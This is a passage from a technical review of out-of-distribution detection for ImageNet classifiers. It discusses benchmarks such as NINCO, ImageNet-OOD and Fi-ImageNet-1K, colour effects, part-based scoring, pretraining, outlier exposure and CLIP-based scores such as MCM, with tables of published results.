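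The way the images were selected probably accounts for much of the rest. Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1K came up in a web search for a known class, and people then accepted it as a member of that class. This resembles the adversarial filtration behind ImageNet-O, with human labellers in place of ResNet-50. An advantage of using people is that the selection doesn't single out one network's mistakes. But because the images were selected this way, an FPR95 of 65% doesn't estimate how often a detector would accept a randomly chosen picture of a closely related class.

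Errors in the training labels could strengthen this effect. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set. If the training set has similar mistakes at the same rate, about 16,000 of its 1.2 million photographs show an unfamiliar object under a known label. A network trained on tayras labelled "weasel" would confidently label a new tayra "weasel", and a distance-based score would find similar images among the weasels.

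The published results don't test this explanation. One test would be to remove such photographs from the training set, retrain the same network and see whether FPR95 falls more on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on NINCO. If it did, part of the apparent failure to detect new classes would be due to the network learning accurately from wrong labels.

### Comparison with people

These error rates are hard to judge because neither NINCO nor Fi-ImageNet-1K includes a measurement of human performance. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider Galápagos fur seals and cat-faced spiders hard for people too. They regard donuts, spaghetti bolognese and chicken quesadillas as more obvious, yet the ViT with the Mahalanobis distance accepted between 69% and 84% of the photographs in each of these classes. Visual similarity that would also fool people can therefore explain only some of the failures.

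The human error rate on images like those in Fi-ImageNet-1K can't be calculated from Fi-ImageNet-1K alone. It contains only images that people wrongly accepted when ImageNet was built, and the calculation also requires the number of similar images they correctly rejected. The labellers also had an easier task than a detector, because they only had to decide whether an image fitted one given class, while a detector has to decide whether it fits any of 1,000.

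The later annotators are no better as a baseline, because they had several tools and still left more than a third of the candidates as ambiguous. Unaided people would probably do worse. For a fair comparison, researchers would show people the list of classes and a mix of known and unfamiliar photographs, ask how sure they were that each photograph belonged to a listed class, and set the confidence threshold so that they accepted 95% of the known ones.

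## Whether the scores respond to a new class or to something else

A photograph can get a low detection score because it shows a new class, because it is an unusual picture of a known class, or because the classifier assigns similar probabilities to several known labels. Most test sets mix these causes. For example, photographs of new species may also differ in style from ImageNet's. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the causes in *ImageNet-OOD*, using new classes photographed in much the same way as the known ones.

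### New classes in ordinary ImageNet photographs

They started from ImageNet-21K and removed the 1,000 known classes, along with every broader or narrower class in WordNet. They also removed every class under "organism", because WordNet arranges living things inconsistently. For example, the "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle, a known class, but WordNet doesn't connect the two.

Comparing each of the remaining 5,074 candidates with every known class would have taken about five million comparisons, so they considered only candidates that share a direct parent with a known class, as coffee makers and microwaves do under "kitchen appliance". That left 13,831 pairs to compare. They rejected classes that people would confuse with a known one, such as violas, which look almost exactly like violins.

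Another rule excluded classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as unusual members of a broader group it already knows. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat would be both a new class and an unusual animal.

The resulting dataset has 31,807 photographs (31,802 by Rozumnyi and colleagues' count) in 637 classes, from fried eggs to bowling balls. It has no animals, so it leaves out cases like the fur seals and spiders that were hardest for detectors in NINCO. The team spent 20 hours choosing classes and six hours reviewing images, or less than a second per photograph, so some known objects probably remain, such as plates in pictures of paella or omelettes.

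### Unusual pictures of known objects

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. They compared ImageNet-OOD with ordinary ImageNet photographs, and then with altered pictures of known objects from ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. A detector of new classes should accept all of these pictures and reject the ordinary-looking photographs in ImageNet-OOD.

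The table gives average AUROC. In the first two columns the known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs, and in the last two the new images are ImageNet-OOD. Max-Cosine is a version of MaxLogit that ignores the length of the feature vector.

| Score | New: OpenImage-O | New: ImageNet-OOD | Known: ImageNet-R | Known: ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
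| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where no score improved on MSP by more than 0.9 points. Among the pictures on which the scores disagreed most, ViM tended to reject those that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to reject those that contain text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both kinds, which may explain the larger improvement there.

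Every score did worse than chance in the last two columns, so each one usually ranked a drawing of a known object as less familiar than an ordinary photograph of a new object. MSP was the least affected.

Yang and colleagues checked whether drawings get low scores because classifiers often mislabel them, which would make a low score a fair warning. They set each score's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and measured the share of correctly classified images that it also rejected. On ordinary ImageNet photographs the shares were similar, at 18% for MSP, 19% for energy and 22% for ViM. On ImageNet-R they were 42%, 61% and 69%, so the newer scores rejected many more correctly classified pictures than MSP did.

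Another possibility is that the renditions are further from the training images. Yang and colleagues sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They fitted a line relating distance to AUROC for each set. At zero distance, the predicted AUROC for energy was between 85.0% and 87.4% on renditions and between 75.5% and 77.9% on new classes. ViM and ReAct also detected renditions more easily, while for MSP the two ranges overlapped. This control depends on the separate network's features, which may miss some of what makes a cartoon look unusual.

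A single photograph of an ostrich shows the effect more directly. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all initially scored it higher than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier still labeled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP still scored it higher than 95% of ImageNet-OOD images. But energy scored it higher than only 84%, and ViM and ReAct higher than only about 61%.

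They also ran the scores on ResNet-50s with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so AUROC should be near 50% on any comparison. The result was near 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but blurred images tended to score as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the response to image quality evidently comes from the network's structure and the scoring formula rather than from training. This test can't show how much of it remains after training.

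### Images the classifier gets wrong

Even the small improvements on ImageNet-OOD did not come from recognising new classes better. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on known images, AUROC splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first part compares new images with known ones that the classifier labels correctly, and the second with known ones that it mislabels.

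| Comparison | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled known images against new ones | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Mislabelled known images against new ones | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly labelled against mislabelled known images | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

For a classifier with 77% accuracy, switching from MSP to MaxLogit would lose 0.5 points on the correctly labelled images and gain 1.6 on the mislabelled ones. MaxLogit gives higher scores to terriers of an uncertain breed, for example, which helps if the aim is to accept every known object but hurts if it is to catch mistakes. When Yang and colleagues counted every mislabelled image as one to reject, MSP had an AUROC of 86.9% on ImageNet-OOD and no other score exceeded 84.8%.

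The right aim depends on what the detector is for. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) deliberately build a score around the classifier's behaviour. The score combines a model of the training images with the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel, so a large change in appearance has little effect on the score if it lies in directions that hardly affect the classifier's output.

### Red ink and black ink

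Anthony, Liang and colleagues found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) that a detector's response to an unfamiliar thing can depend on its colour. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later studies found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching.

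In their main tests, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to label skin lesions malignant or benign, using only photographs without rulers, ink marks or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink or charts. Across these photographs and two smaller industrial collections, they annotated 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact. Red ink resembles a lesion, while green, purple and black ink do not. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black.

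The study evaluated 40 detection methods, with 3,795 combinations of settings in all. For a ResNet-18, AUROC was on average 7.1 points lower on dissimilar colours for scores based on internal features, and 1.5 points lower for scores based mainly on the network's outputs. Almost all of this difference comes from the ink. For the charts alone, the published results show an average drop of about two points for both kinds of score.

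The photographs with black ink might have differed from those with red ink in some other way, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts and changed nothing else. When they turned red, orange and yellow charts black, AUROC fell for 26 of the 30 methods that work on an already trained network. When they changed green, blue, black and grey charts to the average colour of a lesion, AUROC rose for 23 of the 30. Colour itself therefore affects detection, though usually by only a few points.

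Another experiment instead changed the object of interest, the heart, which appears bright in chest X-rays. With a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by 6.3% in AUROC. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect, by 4.3%.

Their explanation is that colour varies a lot among the training images. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions with high variance, so even a large difference in colour adds little to it. In one layer of the skin-lesion network, the directions most sensitive to artefact colour tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most sensitive directions narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar ink for several feature-based methods. Varying the colours during training helped some methods and made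 others worse. The explanation accounts for why black ink goes unnoticed, but not why red ink, whose colour is closer to a lesion's, looks more unfamiliar.

These findings only partly apply to new classes. A picture of a lesion with ink beside it still shows a lesion, so it would be in-distribution under the strict rule that Bitterwolf and colleagues apply to ImageNet. The closest ImageNet case is a photograph of a known and an unknown object together, like the flying fox with the oranges. The 1,000 kinds of object that an ImageNet classifier has to recognise also share no single colour.

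Only the industrial tests involved a new class, which was ink as an unseen defect on metal nuts and pills. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC on the nuts fell from 71% for similar colours to 37% for dissimilar ones, and MSP's fell from 59% to 45%. But there were only 16 such images of nuts and 18 of pills, so a few images could account for much of the difference.

Whole objects are often harder to detect when they resemble a known class, as fur seals resemble sea lions. Resemblance has the opposite effect for red ink, which may be because the ink shares a lesion's colour but little else. The study is good evidence that superficial appearance can change a detector's response, but a poor guide to which new classes an ImageNet detector will miss.

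### Comparing an object part by part

One remedy is to tie the score more closely to the object. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a score for the whole picture can average away a small but important difference, while a score for each small patch picks up too much noise. Their method, CoOD, compares recognisable parts.

CoOD uses CLIP without further training. A language model first lists a few visible parts for each known class, such as the body, handle, rim and base of a bucket. CoOD then finds where each part should be in the picture, blurs everything else, and checks how well the visible region matches the part's name. For class $y$ with a set of parts $\mathcal{P}_y$, the component shift score is

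$$\text{CSS}_y(x) = P(y \mid x) \times \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_y} P(p \mid x_{yp})$$

where $x_{yp}$ is the picture with everything but part $p$ blurred. If CLIP gives a class 80% and each of its four parts 90%, the score is 0.72. If one part gets only 10%, the score falls to 0.56. CoOD uses the class with the highest score.

CoOD also scores the arrangement of the parts by matching points on them to points in a stored 1% of the training images. This second score falls if the parts look right but are in the wrong places. CoOD adds a weighted version of it to the first score.

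Liu and colleagues tested sensitivity to both fine detail and the arrangement of parts. For fine detail, they split a collection of bird photographs into known and new classes, with closely related species in both. For arrangement, they regrouped ImageNet classes with similar parts, such as tricycles and unicycles, and generated pictures of objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. They also compared altered pictures of 314 known classes, including drawings, with ordinary photographs of the other 686 ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues found every score unreliable on a similar comparison.

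The table gives FPR95. The fast version uses the same part names but compares them with the whole picture.

| Test | MSP with CLIP | CoOD, fast version | CoOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 79.6% | 75.6% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 75.9% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 81.0% | 58.6% | 51.4% |
| New bird species | 73.0% | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| Regrouped ImageNet classes | 78.0% | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| Generated misplaced parts | 95.5% | 58.0% | 46.4% |
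| Altered known images, ordinary new ones | 80.0% | 80.2% | 58.1% |

On ImageNet-O, almost all the improvement came without locating any parts, so the longer list of names probably matters more there than locating the parts. Locating them made a large difference on NINCO and on the altered images, where the fast version was no better than MSP. The last row is the most relevant to Yang and colleagues' criticism, and it supports the idea that parts indicate class more consistently than overall appearance does.

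CoOD did worse than the older ODIN score in another test, which used known objects photographed from odd angles and in cluttered rooms. ODIN with CLIP had an AUROC of 95.1%, and CoOD had 93.6%. The full CoOD method is also slow, processing about 1.5 images per second on a high-end graphics card, compared with 89 for MSP. CLIP is a weak starting point for this task. With ordinary scores, EVA02-L had less than half of CoOD's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD, although it had the benefit of training on ImageNet-21K.

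### The case against both kinds of score

Li and colleagues argue that changing the scoring formula can't solve the problem. Output-based scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label applies, while feature-based scores measure whether the image lies far from the training images in a space built to separate known classes. Their tests with pictures of several known objects and with dogs and cats showed that neither measurement is the same as whether the image comes from a new class.

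Combining feature-based and logit-based scores doesn't remove the difficulty, because the logits are computed from the same features. Li and colleagues found that adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP improved detection on textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD. MSP alone had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three test sets.

They extend the argument to methods that model the known images directly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an image $x$ is novel depends on the ratio

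$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x \mid \text{known})}$$

and a model of known images supplies only the denominator. In their example, known data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel data one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the known data rates points near 0 as most familiar, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. But a point at −2 is very unlikely to be novel, and this model rates it as no more familiar than a point at 2. A model centred far to the left, which describes the known data terribly, ranks every point correctly by its chance of being novel and reaches 92.1%, the best possible.

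Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. They started with the bell curves that the Mahalanobis method fits to a ResNet-50's features, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with equal variance in every direction. As they did, the curves described known images less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

The argument shows that these scores can fail, and that describing known images better does not necessarily make a better detector. How often the scores fail has to be measured. A score that measures something other than novelty can still correlate closely with it, and the familiarity hypothesis gives a reason to expect this when new objects lack the features of known ones.

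Results on clean images show that the connection between the scores and a new class can be strong. On NINCO, for example, one vision transformer's FPR95 was about half as high with the Mahalanobis distance as with MSP. This result also limits the scope of Yang and colleagues' finding that newer scores hardly help, because they tested only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to the difficulty of choosing features without novel images. But Müller and Hein lowered the error without such images by normalising the feature vectors. Li and colleagues did not include the normalised distance when they compared the best available scores, so their comparison probably overstates how much of the error cannot be removed.

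These replies are weaker against the claim about what a classifier learns from known classes alone. The transformer with the good NINCO result had also trained on ImageNet-21K, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted most of ImageNet-OOD even with the score that worked best for it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that broad pretraining generally helps, because it can lead a network to learn features that the known classes don't require.

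## What changes when training includes more classes or examples of outliers

A network that only has to name 1,000 classes doesn't need to learn how a fur seal differs from a sea lion. Researchers can make such distinctions necessary by first training it on many more classes. They can also train it to make low-confidence predictions on outliers, which are pictures from outside the known classes.

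### Pretraining on ImageNet-21K

In pretraining, the network learns to classify about 14 million photographs into the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K. Researchers then replace its last layer with one that has 1,000 outputs and continue training on ImageNet-1K, a step called fine-tuning. The finished classifier can predict only the 1,000 known classes, but fine-tuning starts from features learned by separating all the ImageNet-21K classes.

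Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50 scored by MSP. Its AUPR on ImageNet-O rose from 16.20% to 21.86%, where chance is 16.67%. They warn that this improvement is less meaningful than it seems because ImageNet-O's photographs overlap with those in ImageNet-21K, so the network may have trained on test photographs with their correct labels.

The gain is small given that advantage, and 21.86% seems at odds with their warning that the test becomes trivial for models trained on ImageNet-21K. Both can be true if the warning applies to a classifier that keeps all its ImageNet-21K outputs, because it could label the sun's surface "photosphere". After fine-tuning removes that output, MSP reflects only how the 1,000 known classes compare with one another.

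### What "never seen" means after pretraining

A classifier pretrained on photographs of photospheres and then fine-tuned without them has no label for a photosphere, so photospheres are still OOD even though the network has learned from them. A good result on ImageNet-O then shows that the classifier can reject classes that were in its pretraining data but are not among its current labels. It is weaker evidence about classes that were in neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning data.

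Overlap between pretraining data and supposedly novel test classes was a problem before the current benchmarks. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) showed that fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer improved near-OOD detection, even with simple scores such as MSP and the Mahalanobis distance. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) credits earlier teams with similar findings for images and for language. One of the main tests in the 2021 paper was CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but other researchers pointed out that ImageNet-21K contains many of the CIFAR classes, so the network may have already seen the supposedly novel classes during pretraining.

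Bitterwolf and colleagues used NINCO to check whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps only by showing the network the test classes in advance. They sorted NINCO's classes into those that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't, with help from a classifier for all 21,843 ImageNet-21K classes. If advance exposure were the only reason pretraining helped, the benefit should be much larger for the overlapping group, but they found no substantial difference. They caution that several networks without pretraining also gave quite different results on the two groups, so the groups were not equally hard to begin with. A class without an exact match may also have close relatives in ImageNet-21K.

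Training a model on a class doesn't guarantee that it will detect that class as an outlier either. The ViT that accepted nearly all of NINCO's fur seals as in-distribution had been trained on fur seals in ImageNet-21K.

Training on the test photographs themselves may matter more than training on the same classes. In the results of Rozumnyi and colleagues, ConvNeXtV2-L, which trained on ImageNet-21K's labels, and DINOv3-7B, which learned its features from unlabelled images, perform almost equally well on NINCO. But ConvNeXtV2-L's FPR95 is 8 to 13 points lower on ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, which all take their photographs from ImageNet-21K. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two networks differ in many other ways and ConvNeXtV2-L is also 13 points better on Species, whose photographs come from elsewhere.

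### Which pretraining helps

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested seven networks with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table gives FPR95 on NINCO, first with the Mahalanobis distance and then with whichever score worked best for each version.

| Network | Mahalanobis, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Best score, ImageNet-1K only | Best score, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384 | 60.0% | 27.5% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
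| BiT | 83.5% | 50.0% | 64.1% | 40.7% |
| SwinV2-B | 63.9% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 37.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 65.8% | 49.6% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| DeiT3-B-384 | 64.0% | 53.9% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 62.5% | 62.9% | 54.4% | 45.4% |
| DeiT3-B-224 | 69.0% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 53.2% |

When each network was evaluated with its best score, all of them improved, by 17 points on average. Results with the Mahalanobis distance hardly changed for SwinV2-B and EfficientNetV2-M, so using that score alone would have missed their improvement.

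Part of the benefit of pretraining comes from higher accuracy, because MSP tends to detect outliers better on more accurate classifiers. But accuracy can't explain all of it. The pretrained BiT has an accuracy of 82.3%, lower than most of the networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone, but with the detection score that worked best for it, it detected NINCO's images better than any of those networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pretraining also produces better features for detection.

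Adding data of another kind did not have the same effect. The next table compares the ViT with slightly more accurate networks. The EfficientNet used JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, through a method called noisy student training. The image-text models started with CLIP-style training, and two of them then trained on ImageNet-12K, a labelled collection of about 12,000 classes, before ImageNet-1K.

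| Network and pretraining | Accuracy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7, JFT-300M | 86.8% | 63.2% | 87.4% | 55.7% |
| ViT, image-text (OpenAI) | 86.2% | 64.9% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| ViT, image-text (LAION) | 86.6% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 49.1% |
| ViT, image-text (OpenAI), then ImageNet-12K | 87.0% | 48.8% | 57.7% | 39.1% |
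| ViT, image-text (LAION), then ImageNet-12K | 87.2% | 50.2% | 52.6% | 40.1% |

Without JFT-300M, the same EfficientNet design had lower accuracy, 84.9%, but its best FPR95 was slightly better, at 53.7%. The two image-text models gained less than one point of accuracy from the ImageNet-12K stage, while their best FPR95 fell by 9 and 15 points. So training to separate many labelled classes seems to help detection in a way that accuracy on the 1,000 known classes doesn't measure. DINOv3-7B's 18.1% on NINCO suggests that labels aren't essential, at least for a network with 6.7 billion parameters trained on a much larger collection of images.

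Müller and Hein (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, using a large pool of vision transformers. They found that the exact type of pretraining strongly affected both how well the models detected outliers overall and which score worked well. This fits the ViT in the table, whose unusually regular features suit the Mahalanobis distance.

The benefit is much smaller for the most closely related classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the same seven pairs of networks on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered FPR95 in all seven pairs, but by only 4.7 points on average. The ViT improved most, but it still accepted 69.0% of the unfamiliar images, down from 79.7%.

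### Training choices without extra data

How a network is trained on ImageNet-1K also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet-1K, using 21 scores and eight OOD test sets. The networks had the same architecture and training data, so differences between them came mainly from their training recipes.

In this study, more accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the ordinary ResNet-50. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Many of the networks in this range had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network resist small changes to pixels but lowers its accuracy. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08. This decline is very weak, so the safer reading is that further accuracy stops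 helping on average.

Some scores lost more than the average. SCALE and ReAct got clearly worse as accuracy rose, while GEN hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including mixup and CutMix (which pastes part of one picture into another), made features sparser and narrowed the range of the largest logits. Known and unfamiliar images then overlapped more. These results are better evidence that modern training recipes can make scores such as energy unreliable than the earlier comparisons of single networks were. But comparing full recipes can't show which change is responsible, because each recipe changes several things at once.

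They also measured how much different factors contributed to the variation in AUROC. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%. The particular pairing of network and score accounted for 21%, more than the network or the score did by itself. SCALE had the best average rank over all 56 networks, but its results varied widely. For a network with an unusual training recipe, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours or the relative Mahalanobis distance.

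### Outlier exposure

Pretraining gives a network more to learn from but never tells it to be unsure. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, does so directly. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln p_i(x')\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on a known image $x$ with label $y$, which falls as the correct class gets a higher probability. The second applies to an outlier $x'$ and is lowest when all $K$ classes get the same probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the outliers count.

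With three classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% adds 3.08 to the second term. An even spread adds 1.10, the lowest possible value. This training is meant to make the network unsure about unfamiliar things that were not among its outliers as well, so that MSP can detect them.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, compares outlier exposure, which needs no extra output, with adding an explicit OOD class. Adding the class to a fine-tuned network disrupted its features, so training for that version had to restart from ImageNet weights. The study describes the explicit class as a sort of upper bound on what is achievable when the OOD images are known and labelled in advance, which they rarely are.

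Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about outliers, can also make it unsure about objects it should recognise. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known objects with an altered appearance, which is a large loss for a system that has to recognise the same objects in changing conditions.

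### Outlier exposure on full-size ImageNet

Outlier exposure at first worked only on smaller pictures, such as the 64 × 64 pixels of Tiny ImageNet, but researchers have since applied it to full-size ImageNet-1K. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with outliers from ImageNet-21K-P, a processed version of ImageNet-21K. These are average results on plants, two sets of scenes, and textures:

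| Method | Uses outliers | FPR95 | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 49.5% | 68.7% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 61.9% | 75.9% |
| VPC | Yes | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| RecOE | Yes | 36.3% | 75.7% |

The ordinary method now runs without harming accuracy, but it did worse than Mahalanobis++, which needs no outliers. The ordinary method's 13-point lead over MSP is also hard to interpret, because the scores without outliers used a network with 68.7% accuracy, well below the 76.2% of an ordinary ResNet-50. Part of the lead may come from that weaker network.

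RecOE, Shen and colleagues' own method, applies the outliers to the features instead of the probabilities. It learns one set of directions that describes known images well and another that describes outliers well, with 512 directions in each. For either set, the reconstruction error is the squared length of whatever part of an image's features those directions can't express:

$$E(x) = \lVert \hat{h} - UU^T\hat{h} \rVert^2$$

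Here $\hat{h}$ is the feature vector after scaling to length 1 and subtracting an average, and the columns of $U$ are the directions. This error resembles the residual in ViM, except that ViM uses only known images and leaves the network unchanged. The RecOE detection score is the error with the outlier directions minus the error with the known ones. For example, an image with an outlier error of 0.6 and a known error of 0.2 scores 0.4 and looks familiar, while one with errors of 0.3 and 0.5 scores −0.2 and looks unfamiliar. Training also adjusts the network's features so that each group of images fits its own directions well and the other group's badly.

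The fairest comparison in the paper uses a version of RecOE that leaves the weaker network unchanged and learns only the directions. Its FPR95 was 46.8%, compared with 49.5% for Mahalanobis++ on the same network, so using outliers lowered the rate by less than three points. Most of RecOE's advantage appeared only when the whole network was trained with outliers, and that version also had much higher accuracy.

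### Whether the outliers resemble the test

RecOE's average combines very different results:

| Test set | Mahalanobis++ | RecOE |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 50.2% | 7.9% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 66.2% | 30.7% |
| Scenes (Places) | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Textures | 5.7% | 55.1% |

RecOE probably handles plants better than textures because ImageNet-21K has many plant classes, while close-ups of textures look unlike most of its photographs. RecOE accepted almost ten times as many textures as Mahalanobis++ did. A designer would therefore choose RecOE if they expected plants, but would be much better off without it if they expected unfamiliar surfaces.

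Shen and colleagues also report a near-OOD FPR95 of 41.2%, compared with 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. However, common near-OOD sets such as SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, as do the training outliers. When the test set and training outliers overlap, the test partly measures whether the network recognizes what it was trained to reject. For the same reason, ImageNet-O can't fairly test a detector trained on outliers from ImageNet-21K.

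Basart's suggestion for ImageNet-O avoids this by taking the outliers from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that don't count as known. Shen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with 100 ImageNet-1K classes as known and 800 others as outliers, but did not test it on ImageNet-O. RecOE had a better FPR95 than ordinary outlier exposure (63.6% compared with 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% compared with 85.8%). They take this as a sign that RecOE doesn't depend solely on a diverse set of outliers, though it lost much of its clear lead without such a set.

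Some studies train on outliers from the same classes or dataset as the test outliers. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) fine-tunes a transformer on the training part of an OOD dataset and tests it on the other part. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan assumed that a few labelled examples of the test outliers were available, and trained a small classifier on the network's features to identify both the known and the outlier classes. They repeated the outlier examples to balance the classes. With CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images and one example from each of ten outlier classes, each example would appear 500 times. This design is reasonable for a factory that keeps seeing the same few kinds of foreign object, but it provides little evidence about how a detector would handle objects that nobody has anticipated.

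Outliers that contain known objects cause another problem. A fifth of ImageNet-O's photographs contain one even after a careful manual check, so the share is probably higher among unchecked outliers from the same source. If the outliers include photographs of pickles, one part of training teaches the network to give cucumbers high confidence and another teaches it to give them low confidence.

### Generated outliers

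No collection of outliers covers everything unfamiliar, so several methods create new ones. MixOE blends the pixels of known images and outliers. DivOE alters existing outliers to make them more varied, using the same kind of optimisation that produces adversarial examples. Dream-OOD uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make realistic pictures of things outside the known classes.

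In Shen and colleagues' ImageNet-1K comparison, the average FPR95 (lower is better) was 60.1% for DivOE, 61.9% for ordinary outlier exposure, and 70.1% for MixOE. On CIFAR-10, with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, MixOE roughly matched ordinary outlier exposure and DivOE was about two points better. Altering outliers therefore brought modest gains at best in these tests, far less than RecOE gained by using the same outliers differently.

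Blending pixels also produces double exposures that look like neither a known object nor a plausible new one. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead blends the logits of known images and outliers to make the network's outputs change smoothly between the two, especially for outliers close to the known classes. The paper reports fewer abrupt changes near class boundaries.

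Realistic generated images of near-OOD objects could in principle fill the same gap. But the more closely a generated animal resembles a sea lion, the harder it is to say whether it is one, so people would have to check the training images by hand, as they did for ImageNet-O and NINCO, which is slow.

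## Image-text models and the use of names for unfamiliar things

Outliers can be words as well as pictures. An image-text model such as CLIP can compare a photograph with any phrase, so a researcher can add the word "tayra" to a detector without finding or generating a photograph of a tayra.

### Scoring an image against the known names

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, whose output vectors have the same length. Training on 400 million captioned images from the internet made the vectors of matching images and captions more similar. Each known class is represented by a phrase such as "a photo of a weasel", so the list of classes can change without retraining.

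Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a detection score, maximum concept matching (MCM). It is MSP with similarities in place of logits:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the $i$-th of $K$ known names, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, average FPR95 on four older test sets was 42.7% for MCM and 69.1% for the largest similarity without softmax. Ming and colleagues explain that the largest similarities of known and unfamiliar images overlap, but that a known image's best match stands out more from its other matches than an unfamiliar image's does.

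One vector for the whole image mixes everything in the picture. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, therefore also compare each small region with the known names, and add the best regional score to the ordinary one:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + \lambda S_{\text{local}}(x)$$

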